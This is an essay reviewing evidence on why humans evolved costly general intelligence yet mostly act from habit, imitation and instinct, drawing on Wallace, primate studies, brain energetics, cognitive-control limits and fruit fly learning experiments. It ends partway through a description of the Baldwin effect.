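# Why Humans Have General Intelligence but Mostly Act on Habit, Imitation and Instinct

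## The puzzle and what has to be explained

General intelligence is the ability to solve many kinds of problems, including kinds for which neither evolution nor experience has provided an answer. Humans have far more of it than any other animal. It lets them predict an eclipse or find a treatment for a disease their ancestors never encountered. Yet people use it very little in most of what they do each day. They eat what their parents ate, take the usual road to work and flinch from a snake before thinking about it. Biologists and psychologists have long asked why natural selection would favor an ability that uses so much of the body's resources in an animal that so often manages without it.

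### Wallace's objection

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, raised an early form of the question as an objection to their theory. He did so at the end of *Sir Charles Lyell on Geological Climates and the Origin of Species*, his anonymous review of Lyell's geology books in the April 1869 *Quarterly Review*. He wrote that natural selection could have given the people he called savages only "a brain a little superior to that of an ape" (quoted in Downes, *Evolution of Mind*).

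Wallace set out the full argument in 1870 in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*. On Darwin's own account, natural selection improves a creature only as far as it needs to survive against its competitors, so it cannot produce an organ that is useless to its owner or out of proportion to its use. Wallace compared skulls and put the relative brain size of the great apes at 10 on average, "savages" at 26 and Europeans at 32. But he thought the daily life of a hunter-gatherer demanded little more than a wolf or a fox could manage, and that a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for it. He concluded that the human brain was "an organ that seems prepared in advance", and inferred that some higher power had guided its growth.

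In his letter *To A. R. Wallace 14 April 1869*, Darwin praised the rest of the review but told his friend "I differ grievously from you". He saw no need for an additional cause in the human case, and the remarks read to him as if someone else had added them. He gave no counter-argument because the subject was too long for a letter. He was already working on the material that became *The Descent of Man* (1871).

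Part of Wallace's case was prejudice. He ranked peoples by skull size, and he took unfamiliarity with European arithmetic for a lack of foresight. Tracking wounded game for two days or settling a feud among cousins takes more intelligence than a fox has. But Wallace was right that there is a gap between what a brain can do and what its owner usually does with it, and that gap is as wide in a London clerk as in a forager. He also noticed that the higher faculties appear when "special circumstances call them forth".

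Wallace also mistakenly treated an organ's value as if it depended only on how often, or how fully, its owner uses it. Selection also responds to how much is at stake on each occasion. Suppose, for illustration, that having a brain capable of reasoning reduces the number of children a woman raises by 1 percent. Suppose also that one lifetime in ten brings a crisis that only reasoning can solve, and that people who cannot reason then lose 30 percent of their children. Averaged across the population, reasoning saves 3 percent of children and loses 1 percent, so selection favours it even though nine owners in ten never meet the crisis. But Wallace was right that selection cannot favour an ability, such as algebra, because descendants will need it in ten thousand years. The crises must have happened to ancestors.

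### Two questions

One part of the puzzle is why general intelligence evolved at all, since brain tissue uses a lot of energy even when the ability it supports goes unused. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, give the modern version of Wallace's difficulty. When the same problem recurs over many generations, selection can produce a dedicated solution that works quickly and reliably. Open-ended reasoning needs more brain tissue to solve the same problem, and it may lead to useless or fatal behavior. Burkart and colleagues therefore expect general intelligence to evolve where the social or physical environment is hard to predict.

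The other question is why people who have general intelligence leave it unused for so much of the day. The burden of maintaining the ability cannot explain this, because it is there whether or not they use it. The explanation has to lie in the drawbacks of each use (the time and energy it takes, the errors it brings and the activities it displaces) and in how well habit, imitation and instinct work instead.

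The more effective habit and copying are, the easier it is to explain why people seldom reason, and the harder it is to explain how reasoning was useful enough to evolve. An account that addresses only one of these questions has probably made the other harder to answer.

### Ways of finding food

A woman foraging in a valley she has known since childhood spits out a bitter root, as a baby would. This is an instinct, a behaviour that develops reliably without learning. When she reaches her usual spot on the riverbank, she starts to dig, even if the camp already has more tubers than it can eat. This is a habit, a learned response that its usual situation triggers even when the person no longer wants the result. She roasts the tubers because her mother did, which is social learning, or acquiring behaviour from others. Social learning is called imitation where she copied the actions themselves,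 such as the angle of the digging stick. She found out for herself that plants in the shade have fatter roots, which is individual learning and can come from her own trials, observation or reasoning. She leaves a patch after five empty holes in a row. This rule is a heuristic, a simple decision rule that ignores some of the available information, in this case the season, the soil and the distance to the next patch.

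Then the river dries up, and the family crosses a ridge into unfamiliar country. The usual bank isn't there to trigger her digging. She still dislikes bitterness, but that doesn't help her work out where to look. She notices that wild pigs have turned over the soil beneath a creeper and infers that something edible grows there. But she remembers that pigs can safely eat things that people can't, so she decides to eat a very small piece and wait a day. This is deliberation, working out an action by reasoning about its consequences at the time of choice. It draws on general intelligence because she had neither inherited nor learned the answer. If she meets locals, she will probably do better to watch what they dig up.

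Some of these words describe where a behaviour came from (instinct, social learning, individual learning), and the others describe how she selects it now. A behaviour with any of these origins can be selected in any of these ways. The roasting began as copying and is now a habit, and the trick with the pigs will become one too if it keeps working.

That makes it hard to tell from the outside how much of a person's behaviour came partly from reasoning. Burkart and colleagues distinguish primary modules, which evolved and develop similarly throughout a species, from secondary modules, which are skills an individual learned with effort and practised until they became automatic. If an experimenter interrupts a digging wasp while it measures a hole, the wasp must restart the whole sequence, which no wasp worked out. A chess player's grasp of a position is just as fast, but it comes from years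 of study. Speed and ease are therefore weak evidence of whether a behaviour evolved or was learned. Variation within a species is better evidence. For example, chimpanzees from tool-using communities see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from communities without tools do not.

### What "general intelligence" can mean

Researchers use the phrase for at least three things, and a good deal of the argument comes from sliding between them.

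The g factor is a statistic derived from the correlations between mental tests. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others, a pattern that psychologists call the positive manifold. Factor analysis is used to find a single hidden variable that would account for as much of this correlation as possible, and a test's correlation with that variable is called its loading. Burkart and colleagues report that in humans g typically explains around 40 percent of the variation in test performance, and that it predicts school achievement, job performance and even survival. These findings don't explain what g is. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* quotes the psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh, who held that g reflects only the fact that the scores correlate, and that nobody has much idea why they do.

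A shared mental process would be one that many tasks use. Working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind and manipulate it, is a common candidate.

Breadth of success is how many kinds of problem a creature can solve, including unfamiliar ones. Wallace could not account for this ability.

Any of these can exist without the others. The g factor measures differences between individuals, so reasoning would contribute nothing to g if everyone were equally good at it. A mind with several hundred specialised mechanisms might succeed at a very wide range of tasks without a common process behind that success.

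A g factor can also appear when no process is common to all the tests. In an invented example, six abilities, A to F, vary independently from person to person, and each of three tests is scored as the simple sum of four of them. The first test draws on A, B, C and D, the second on C, D, E and F, and the third on A, B, E and F. No ability enters all three tests, but each pair of tests shares two abilities out of four and so correlates at 0.5. A principal components analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, would find a dominant component accounting for two thirds of the variation.

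Correlations between mental abilities could also arise during development. In the mutualism model of van der Maas and colleagues (2006), which Burkart and colleagues discuss, mental processes start out independent and then help one another grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn to reason about new subjects. In this model, the correlations are real, but they appear late and have no single cause.

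Some evidence nonetheless supports shared machinery. Burkart and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.72 between working memory and g in humans. That is high, but it has the same weakness as the correlations it is meant to explain, since a working-memory test may itself draw on several abilities. Training experiments are more informative, because if training one capacity improves performance on a range of other tasks, those tasks probably depend on it. In mice, training on working memory raised g, mainly by improving selective attention. The animals' g scores also predicted how well they searched an unfamiliar maze and inferred the meaning of a new item by exclusion. However, the samples were small (29 mice in one of the training experiments), and the test batteries for mice cover a narrow range of problems.

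### One ability or many

The older dispute is about how a mind can handle many kinds of problems. According to the modular view, the mind consists largely of modules, mechanisms that each handle one kind of problem quickly, automatically and without drawing on everything else the animal knows. According to the general view, some processes work across all kinds of problems.

In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby, the best-known defenders of the modular view, distinguish dedicated intelligence, which solves a predefined set of problems well, from improvisational intelligence, which uses new or temporary local conditions to improvise solutions. A desert ant that wanders far over bare ground and then runs home in a straight line has the dedicated kind. So does a male mouse that stops killing pups a few days before any of his own could be born, because mating started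 a timer in his nervous system. Cosmides and Tooby accept that humans can improvise but deny that improvisation accounts for most of what humans do. They attribute a very large share of intelligent human behaviour to dedicated programs for such things as grammar, food aversion and navigation.

They also think improvisation is hard to evolve. They propose that it arose when evolution bundled more and more specialised programs together and embedded them in what they call a scope syntax, a set of adaptations for handling information that is true only in certain places or at certain times. For example, a forager who learns that the river patch is bare this month has to use that fact without concluding that river patches are always bare.

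Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, agree that modules are the best answer to problems that recur in stable form, and that a pure all-purpose reasoner could never have evolved. Such a creature would face the frame problem. With no sense of what matters, it could not tell which of endlessly many facts and actions to consider. They argue that motives provide this sense. A hungry child has a problem to solve and can tell it is solved when the hunger eases, but hunger does not dictate the solution. The child can cry for its mother, watch what others eat, find a solution by chance or make a plan. Selection can then favor any mechanism that gets the child fed, however general, even if the problem has never come up before in that form.

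Chiappe and MacDonald's animal example is the raven. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string, and some ravens got it by pulling up a length with the beak, pinning it with a foot and pulling again. They did so soon after first meeting the problem, which is evidence against slow trial and error. Like Heinrich, Chiappe and MacDonald think the birds ran through the actions mentally beforehand. The evidence for this is weaker, because each pull brings the meat visibly closer, and that might be enough to prompt the next pull. Chiappe and MacDonald also allow that each single movement may be innate and only the sequence new.

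So both camps agree that people solve new problems and that a blank slate could not. They still disagree about what does the improvising, and the answer affects how much of Wallace's problem is left to explain. If human breadth comes from many specialized mechanisms, selection may have favored each one because it was useful in daily life, and only whatever coordinates them needs a separate explanation. A general process with its own large share of brain tissue would have to provide a larger benefit, either by solving new problems or by helping with a great many familiar ones.

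Burkart and colleagues take a position between the two, and they address the frame problem mostly through social learning. They argue that general abilities could evolve alongside simple biases that steer them, and that following one's elders is an effective bias that takes little effort. Young orangutans are very wary of anything they have not seen their mother or another familiar animal handle, so they first learn about objects that have helped an adult survive. Even imitation usually needs individual practice afterwards, so selection for learning from others would tend to strengthen individual learning as well.

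### What other primates show

If general intelligence evolved, relatives of humans should have some of it. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same battery of physical and social tasks to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks but much better than either ape on the social ones. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that Herrmann's team read this as no support for general intelligence. Tests within a single species have given mixed results. When Herrmann's team later analyzed individual scores, they found no single general factor, or g, in the chimpanzees, but they found none in the children either, so the battery can miss g even in humans. William Hopkins and colleagues then gave a shortened version to 99 chimpanzees and did find g, with about half of its variation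 heritable. Burkart and colleagues, who review both studies, consider the case for g strong in rodents but say that researchers still have to establish whether it amounts to general intelligence, above all in primates.

In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) compared primate species using published reports of behavior rather than tests. They searched more than 4,000 articles from 75 years of primate research for reports of innovation, social learning, tool use and extractive foraging (getting at hidden food, such as nuts in shells), and added published counts of tactical deception. They corrected each count for how much researchers had studied the species. Across 62 species, those that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the other four, and a single component explained over 65 percent of the variation.

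Observers may see cleverness where they expect it, but Reader and colleagues got equivalent results when they reran the analysis without the great apes. Related species also resemble one another because they share ancestors, and when the team allowed for this, the component shrank to 53 percent. A species' score on the component predicted its performance in laboratory tests, accounting for 36 percent of the variation across 18 species. The score also correlated with three of four measures of brain size, but it had no significant relationship with group size. High scores seem to have evolved separately in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes. Some of the underlying data are lopsided, however, as *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* attributes 96 percent of recorded cases of primate tool use to just three genera, those of the chimpanzees, the orangutans and the capuchins.

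The 65 percent cannot settle the dispute over modules because, as the three invented tests illustrate, separate abilities would also rise and fall together if the same ways of life demanded all of them. Reader and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that their data are evidence against the extreme view that each ability evolves independently. For the question of why people reason so seldom, it may matter more that social learning and innovation load on the same component, at 0.82 and 0.75. Species that copy more also tend to invent more, so copying is evidently not an inferior substitute for invention that cleverer animals outgrow.

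*A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) pooled individual results from 99 chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans, gorillas, spider monkeys, capuchins and long-tailed macaques on 17 tasks in four areas: holding back an impulse, remembering where food was, following a hidden reward as cups changed places, and choosing the cloth or string that had food on it. In the paper's statistical model, some species being better at everything accounted for 17 percent of the variation, and species being better in particular areas accounted for another 17 percent. For example, spider monkeys outdid all the others with cloths and strings, and orangutans stood out at restraint. Consistent differences between individuals of the same species accounted for less than 4 percent. The remaining 66 percent was noise, which is unsurprising because many tasks gave each animal only one to three trials.

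Amici and colleagues conclude that primate minds are at least partly modular. The reversals between species support this conclusion, but the even split equally supports a general component. There are also reasons to treat the numbers as rough. Four of the six experimenters had tested only one area each, so some apparent specialisation could reflect differences between experimenters, although the specialised share was still 13 percent when the team restricted the analysis to the three monkey species, which one person had tested. Six of the seven species also belong to lineages that Reader and colleagues place among the high scorers, and a sample without lemurs or marmosets has less room for overall differences. Amici and colleagues doubt that this explains the contrast with earlier work. But few of their tasks required an animal to invent anything, so the share they found for overall species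 differences may reflect common demands on memory and attention more than improvisation.

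## What a flexible brain costs to own and to use

The primates that innovate and copy most tend to have large brains, and they belong to only a few lineages. If these abilities help an animal survive, something must have kept the other lineages from evolving more of them. The most likely obstacle is the carrying cost, which is the burden of having these abilities whether or not the animal uses them. The use cost is separate and covers the drawbacks of each use.

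### Feeding the brain

The adult human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its resting energy, as Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) report in *The metabolic costs of cognition*. It runs on about 17 watts, or 350 kilocalories a day. Most mammals use 3 to 4 percent of their resting energy on the brain, and monkeys and apes use about 8 percent, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. The human share is high mainly because humans have so many neurons. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* presents evidence that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, and the human brain has about ten times as many as a rodent brain of the same size would.

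Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* that a starving animal cannot cut back on the energy it supplies to its brain, and that an interruption usually does lasting harm.

The brain takes its largest share of the body's energy in childhood. Kuzawa and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, combined brain scans of glucose uptake with measurements of brain volume. They estimated that the brain takes between 50 and 60 percent of resting energy at birth. Its share peaks at around the age of five, at about two thirds of resting energy and 43 percent of daily energy needs. Older estimates by Malcolm Holliday put the peak at birth, at 87 percent of resting energy, and gave 44 percent for a five-year-old. The later peak is plausible because young brains make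 and prune many synapses, which raises the energy they use per gram. Kuzawa and colleagues also found that children gain weight most slowly at the age when the brain takes the most energy, and faster as its demand falls, which is what one would expect if the body delays growth to feed the brain.

Slow growth also carries a risk, because a child who matures later is more likely to die before having children. If 2 percent of young people died each year (an invented figure), nearly a tenth of them would die during a five-year delay. Larger-brained species generally take longer to reach adulthood and reproduce more slowly.

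### How human ancestors could afford it

In *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis* (1995), Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed an explanation for how humans can fuel such a large brain. Humans use about as much energy at rest as other mammals of their size, although the human brain uses far more than its expected share, so some other tissue must use less. The heart, liver, kidneys and gut all use a lot of energy. An animal can hardly manage with a smaller heart, liver or kidneys, but the human gut is about 40 percent smaller than expected for a primate of human size. A small gut can handle only rich, easily digested food. Aiello and Wheeler therefore argued that a better diet let the gut shrink, and that the energy saved went to the brain.

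If this trade-off were general, mammals with large brains for their size should have small guts. Navarrete and colleagues (2011) looked for the pattern in 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates. As *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* recounts, they compared animals by their fat-free weight and found no such relationship for the gut or any other organ that uses a lot of energy. They did find that larger-brained mammals tend to carry less fat. They interpreted fat and large brains as alternative protections against famine, since fat stores energy and a larger brain helps an animal find food. Humans have a good deal of both. Navarrete and colleagues suggested that human ancestors met their brains' energy needs through a steadier food supply and by using less energy for locomotion, growth and reproduction.

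Their result removes the general rule that would have made a gut-for-brain exchange likely, though the exchange could still have happened in one lineage. The first premise has also weakened. Pontzer and colleagues (2016), in *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history*, found that humans burn roughly 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, adjusted for body size. That is enough to run a human brain without taking energy from another organ.

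Even in a species with enough food, a young animal has to feed a growing brain for years before that brain is any good at finding food. Van Schaik and colleagues call this the bootstrapping problem and propose that parents solve it by feeding their young. This fits the broad pattern in birds, where species whose helpless chicks depend on their parents for food end up with larger brains for their size than species whose chicks leave the nest and feed themselves. Across 1,176 bird species, brain size evolved together with the length of time parents provide for their young. In mammals, brains are larger where others help the mother, and a father's help has a stronger effect than that of other helpers, perhaps because he is more reliable.

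These correlations can't show whether larger brains or better-fed young came first. Cleverer parents can bring home more food, and better-fed young can grow larger brains, so each change would encourage the other. Van Schaik and colleagues acknowledge this loop and say that biologists need new statistical methods to separate the two effects. They also infer that selection should enlarge brains more easily for general abilities than for specialized ones. A larger brain must help an animal get enough food to fuel it and the brains of its young, as well as help the animal survive and breed. An ability confined to one problem will seldom do all of that, but a general one might.

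### Hard thinking uses little extra energy

Jamadar and colleagues report that explicit, goal-directed thought raises the brain's glucose consumption by only about 5 percent over rest. For a 17-watt brain, the increase is about 0.7 kilocalories an hour, so a teaspoon of sugar would supply the extra energy for more than twenty hours.

The increase is so small partly because the resting brain is already busy maintaining the electrical charge on its cells, consolidating memories and keeping up background signalling. Jamadar and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that a quieter brain would use less energy but respond slowly when a task began. The networks that people use for attention, working memory and decisions also use more energy at rest than those for sensation and movement. In an experiment that Jamadar and colleagues describe, the largest change came when people went from resting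 to an easy task, and a harder version added little. Moving from a routine task to a demanding one may therefore raise the brain's energy use by less than 5 percent.

So energy can explain why flexible brains are rare, but not why people who have them seldom reason, since choosing not to reason saves almost no energy.

Even if thinking uses little energy in total, parts of the brain could still run short. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* cites animal studies in which mental tasks depleted glucose in particular brain regions while blood glucose stayed the same. *Mental Work Requires Physical Energy* uses similar evidence to argue that local supply limits thought. But it also reports that strong visual stimulation lowers glucose in the visual cortex, and looking at things doesn't feel like work. So local depletion may affect performance, but it probably doesn't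 explain why people avoid reasoning in particular.

### Time and mistakes

Deliberation takes time because the number of possibilities multiplies with each step. Suppose a forager lost in unfamiliar country can choose from five directions at each of three stops, and spends one second imagining each place she might reach. That makes 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 places, which would take her more than two and a half minutes. If a leopard were nearby, she would do better to flee at once. She can save time by ignoring most of the routes, but then she may miss the best one.

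A longer chain of reasoning is also more likely to contain a mistake. If each of ten steps is 95 percent reliable and the errors are independent, the conclusion is right only about 60 percent of the time. (All these numbers are invented.) Comparing many options causes a different error. If eight root patches are equally good and her guesses about them are imprecise, she will usually pick one she overrated. She may walk an extra hour to reach it instead of going to her usual patch, which has at least fed her before.

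Thinking about one thing can also keep a person from thinking about another. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* describes a proposal by Kurzban and colleagues that mental fatigue is a signal to switch to a more worthwhile task, because limited mental resources spent on one task are unavailable for others. A signal like this would help in deciding when planning is worth the time. But the proposal assumes that mental resources are limited. A brain that could imagine all the places at each stop at once would get through the forager's 155 in three seconds without having to neglect anything else.

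### Why deliberate tasks get in each other's way

People evidently can't attend to several things at once. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) notes that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although examining them all together would give a player a huge advantage. Someone at a party can pick one conversation out of the noise but cannot follow the others at the same time.

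A shortage of neurons is unlikely to be the reason. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of simple decisions, and they calculate that the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit fly brains. They found no convincing account of what the scarce resource could be.

Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen, in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* (2021), argue that the limit on cognitive control comes from the way a network reuses what it has learned. A task connects a kind of input to a kind of response through an internal representation, a pattern of activity that stands for, say, the colour of a fruit. Several tasks can use the same representation, and this reuse is a large part of what makes a mind general. For example, a child who has learned to tell red from green while naming fruit learns to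 pick fruit faster because she can already make that distinction.

The same reuse causes interference. When people see the word "red" printed in green and try to name the ink colour, they are slow and make mistakes, because reading the word and naming the ink both lead to speech but call for different answers. Tasks with nothing in common can also interfere through a third task. Suppose someone names the ink colour aloud while pressing a button that depends on the word. The first task links colour to speech and the second links word to hand, but she also knows how to read, which links words to speech. Attending to the word to choose the button therefore prompts her to say it, which makes it harder to name the ink.

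A hypothetical network with three kinds of input and three kinds of response has nine possible tasks. If every task has its own representation, the network can perform three at once, one for each response, but it has to learn all nine from scratch. If all the tasks that start from the same input share a representation, the network has only three representations to learn. Once it knows all nine tasks, however, a third task will link any two that it tries together, so it can perform only one at a time without interference. Adding neurons doesn't help as long as the tasks share representations.

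Musslick and Cohen conclude that doing one deliberate task at a time is a reasonable way to avoid such collisions. Practice can separate two tasks so that they run together, but the network must then learn each one separately and loses some of the benefit of sharing. Much of the support comes from mathematical analysis and simulated networks, which show that the trade-off exists but not that it sets the limit in human brains. The argument would also be weaker if a brain could copy a finished representation into spare tissue, though nobody has shown that it can. The argument does at least explain why a brain with plenty of neurons would still work through one problem at a time, as a consequence of its generality.

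### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister also estimated that human behaviour conveys information at only about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They fix a task, list the actions a person might take in the next second, and calculate the uncertainty, or entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each action. They then subtract the uncertainty that remains once the task and its context are known, because that part is noise. When someone is typing, for example, small differences in how hard they hit a key don't count because they don't change the text.

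A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister applied the same reasoning to record-setting performances in memory and puzzle competitions.

| Task | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 characters a second at 1 bit each | 10 |
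| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |

Some of their other figures are higher, such as 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. It is accurate enough for their main comparison, which is with the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye. Those can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly a hundred million times that estimate.

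The main objection is that they left out unconscious processes such as walking. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that these processes could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has an interest in the answer, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, sampled ten times a second. This treats every position as equally likely and independent of the others, so the true figure must be lower, though it could still be well above 10.

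Other experiments cast doubt on the idea of a fixed rate. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, separated the predictable part of people's movements from their corrections to surprises, and found that the corrections carried more information when the task was harder. People may therefore work below their limit when a task is easy. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them. They estimated the capacity of cognitive control, which selects what reaches conscious thought, at only 3 to 4 bits per second.

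That estimate is probably closer to the speed of deliberation than an expert typist's 10 bits per second is, because she types largely from habit. For the same reason, her rate can't show that reasoning is slower than habit.

Sauerbrei's example of walking may matter more than the exact rate in explaining why people seldom reason. A woman can carry a load down a rough path while listening to her sister tell a story. If she starts working out where the tubers might be, she loses track of the story but keeps her footing. Walking needs little of the capacity that listening and planning compete for, but it would need more if she had to reason out every step.

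## When evolution fixes a behaviour and when it leaves it to learning

Pulling a hand off a hot stone is a reflex, but a forager has to learn which leaves grow above edible roots. Once she has learned this, she recognises the leaves without deliberation. Natural selection could in principle have made this knowledge inborn too, as it has given many insects an inborn preference for the plants they lay their eggs on. Reasoning is one form of individual learning, so it can be useful only where some kind of learning does better than an inborn response.

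### Two conditions for learning

Learning is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within a generation. The biologist David Stephens reached this conclusion in *Change, Regularity, and Value in the Evolution of Animal Learning* (1991), as summarised in Bergman and Feldman's *On the Evolution of Learning* (1994). It refines the usual view that learning is an advantage in a changing world. If the best action is the same in every generation, an inborn response works from the first day and the animal avoids the mistakes it would make while learning. If the best action changes from day to day without any pattern, experience doesn't help the animal predict it, and the animal does just as well by always taking the action that is best on average.

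Evolution leaves a behaviour to learning only when the best behaviour changes a lot from one generation to the next (low environmental stability) and present experience accurately shows which behaviour is best now (high cue reliability).

Whether learning is better than an inborn preference depends on how often each leads to the right choice. Suppose the best roots grow by the river in a fraction p of generations, where p is more than half, and on the hill in the rest. A woman born preferring the river is right with probability p. If she instead follows what she learns in her first season of digging, she is right with probability q. Learning is therefore better only if q is greater than p. If learning also has a disadvantage c, measured on the same scale, q − p has to be greater than c.

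With invented values of p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the hill is better 10 percent of the time and a season's experience points to the better place 80 percent of the time. She should ignore her experience, because even after a season that favoured the hill, the chance that the hill is better is only (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 31 percent. If p fell to 0.6, that chance would be 73 percent, and she should trust her experience.

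*Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) points out that "change" means different things in different models. Change between generations lowers p and favours learning, while change within a lifetime lowers q and works against it.

### Flies that evolved to learn

Biologists can compare species that live in stable and unstable places, but then they have to guess what conditions the animals' ancestors lived in. They can instead breed animals under conditions they set. Fruit flies suit this well because a generation takes about two weeks.

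Dunlap and Stephens (2009) took this approach in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* because, they wrote, biologists had "few hard facts" about how learning evolves. Dunlap-Lehtilä's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (2009), describes the experiment. Over 30 generations, she separately varied how fixed the best action was and how reliable the flies' experience was. The interaction of the two determined whether the flies evolved to learn, as we would expect from comparing p and q.

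She then varied the reliability of smells and colours separately for 40 generations. Flies from populations in which smells were reliable became better at learning about smells than about colours, and the reverse happened where colours were reliable. So selection can adjust what an animal learns easily as well as whether it learns, and an ability to learn can be quite specialised. According to Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, the laboratory lost these flies during the pandemic shutdown, so biologists can't test them on new problems to see how far their abilities extended.

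An earlier experiment shows in more detail what such flies gain. *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) describes Mery's work with Tadeusz Kawecki on where flies lay their eggs. Each generation, 150 flies from each of eight populations could choose between a jelly made with orange juice and one made with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one jelly also contained bitter quinine. For the next six hours, neither did. Mery bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the flavour that had not contained quinine. He switched which flavour contained quinine every generation, so no inborn preference could help for long, but flies could always learn from the quinine which flavour to lay on. Both of Stephens's conditions were therefore met almost perfectly. Eight control populations never encountered quinine.

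From about the fifteenth generation, the experimental flies clearly avoided whichever flavour had been bitter. They changed their preference after a single 45-minute exposure, while control flies needed 135 minutes to learn to avoid pineapple and 225 to learn to avoid orange. The experimental flies still showed the learned avoidance after three hours, while control flies showed none after two. But given 315 minutes of exposure, the control flies learned to avoid the flavour just as strongly, so selection had improved an existing ability rather than created one. The experimental flies also learned better with apple and tomato, flavours their ancestors had not met in the experiment. Without any quinine, they had the same preferences as the controls.

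### What learning cost the flies

The selected and control flies came from the same wild stock, and the selected flies evolved better learning within 15 generations. If better learning is so easy to evolve, wild flies presumably lack it because it has drawbacks. Mery looked for drawbacks both in having the ability, even when it goes unused, and in using it.

To test whether the ability to learn harms flies even when they don't use it, Mery put ten eggs from each population in a vial with ten eggs of a white-eyed laboratory strain and counted how many of each survived to adulthood. When the larvae had plenty of yeast to eat, good and poor learners did equally well. When he cut the yeast from 125 milligrams to 50 or 25, the good learners' larvae competed less well than the poor learners', although the larvae had nothing to learn. The difference remained when he crossed separate populations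 of good learners with one another, which suggests that inbreeding was not the cause. Mery also thinks it unlikely that harmful genes spread because they sat close to the genes for learning, since the flies descended from a large, mixed population. He did not find out what made the larvae weaker.

To measure the harm from using the ability to learn, he made adult flies learn every day for 24 days by putting quinine in the pineapple jelly one day and in the orange jelly the next. Other flies from the same populations were kept the same way without quinine. The good learners gradually laid fewer eggs than their untrained relatives, but the poor learners did not, which suggests that learning was responsible rather than the quinine itself. However, only two of the five good-learning populations showed a clear drop. Towards the end, the populations that were still learning best tended to have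 the largest drops in egg-laying, with a correlation of −0.93, though a correlation across five populations is fragile.

The results count against one explanation Mery considered, that old lessons interfered with new ones and left the flies wary of both flavours. If that were so, the populations that had become worst at learning should also have lost the most eggs, but the opposite happened. He suggests that storing and erasing memories uses energy or protein that would otherwise go into eggs. Nobody measured this directly, and the flies had fruit for only six hours a day, so a small loss of either could have mattered more than usual. The finding doesn't conflict with the low energy use of hard thinking in humans, because forming new memories every day for most of a lifetime is different from reasoning for an hour.

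Both results fit the pattern in larger animals, where a flexible brain is hardest to sustain when food is scarce. They also mean that c is above zero, so learning will not evolve where experience is only slightly better than instinct.

### How a learned behaviour can become inborn

According to Stephens's first condition, learning should not evolve where the best action is always the same. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, tested this by breeding each fly population only from eggs laid on one flavour, orange for some populations and pineapple for others. In half of the populations, the flies could also learn from quinine which flavour to avoid. Those flies evolved better learning even though the best choice never changed.

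The likely reason is that the flies had not yet evolved the inborn preference they needed. Until that preference evolves, an animal that can learn the right choice has an advantage, even if the right choice never changes. Stephens's conditions describe how evolution should eventually turn out, and learning may be useful for many generations before then.

Learning might even help selection make a behaviour innate. This idea dates from the 1890s and is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin. Animals that can learn a useful behaviour survive in conditions for which their instincts are poor, and over many generations selection favours those born with more of the behaviour already in place. This can happen without anything an animal learns entering its genes.

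Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed how this could work with a computer simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each simulated animal has 20 switches in its brain, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of settings is useful. An animal with 19 switches right does no better than one with none right, so without learning, selection can't favour animals that are closer to the right combination. Even if an animal is born with all 20 switches right, its offspring probably won't inherit the full combination, because some of their genes come from the other parent.

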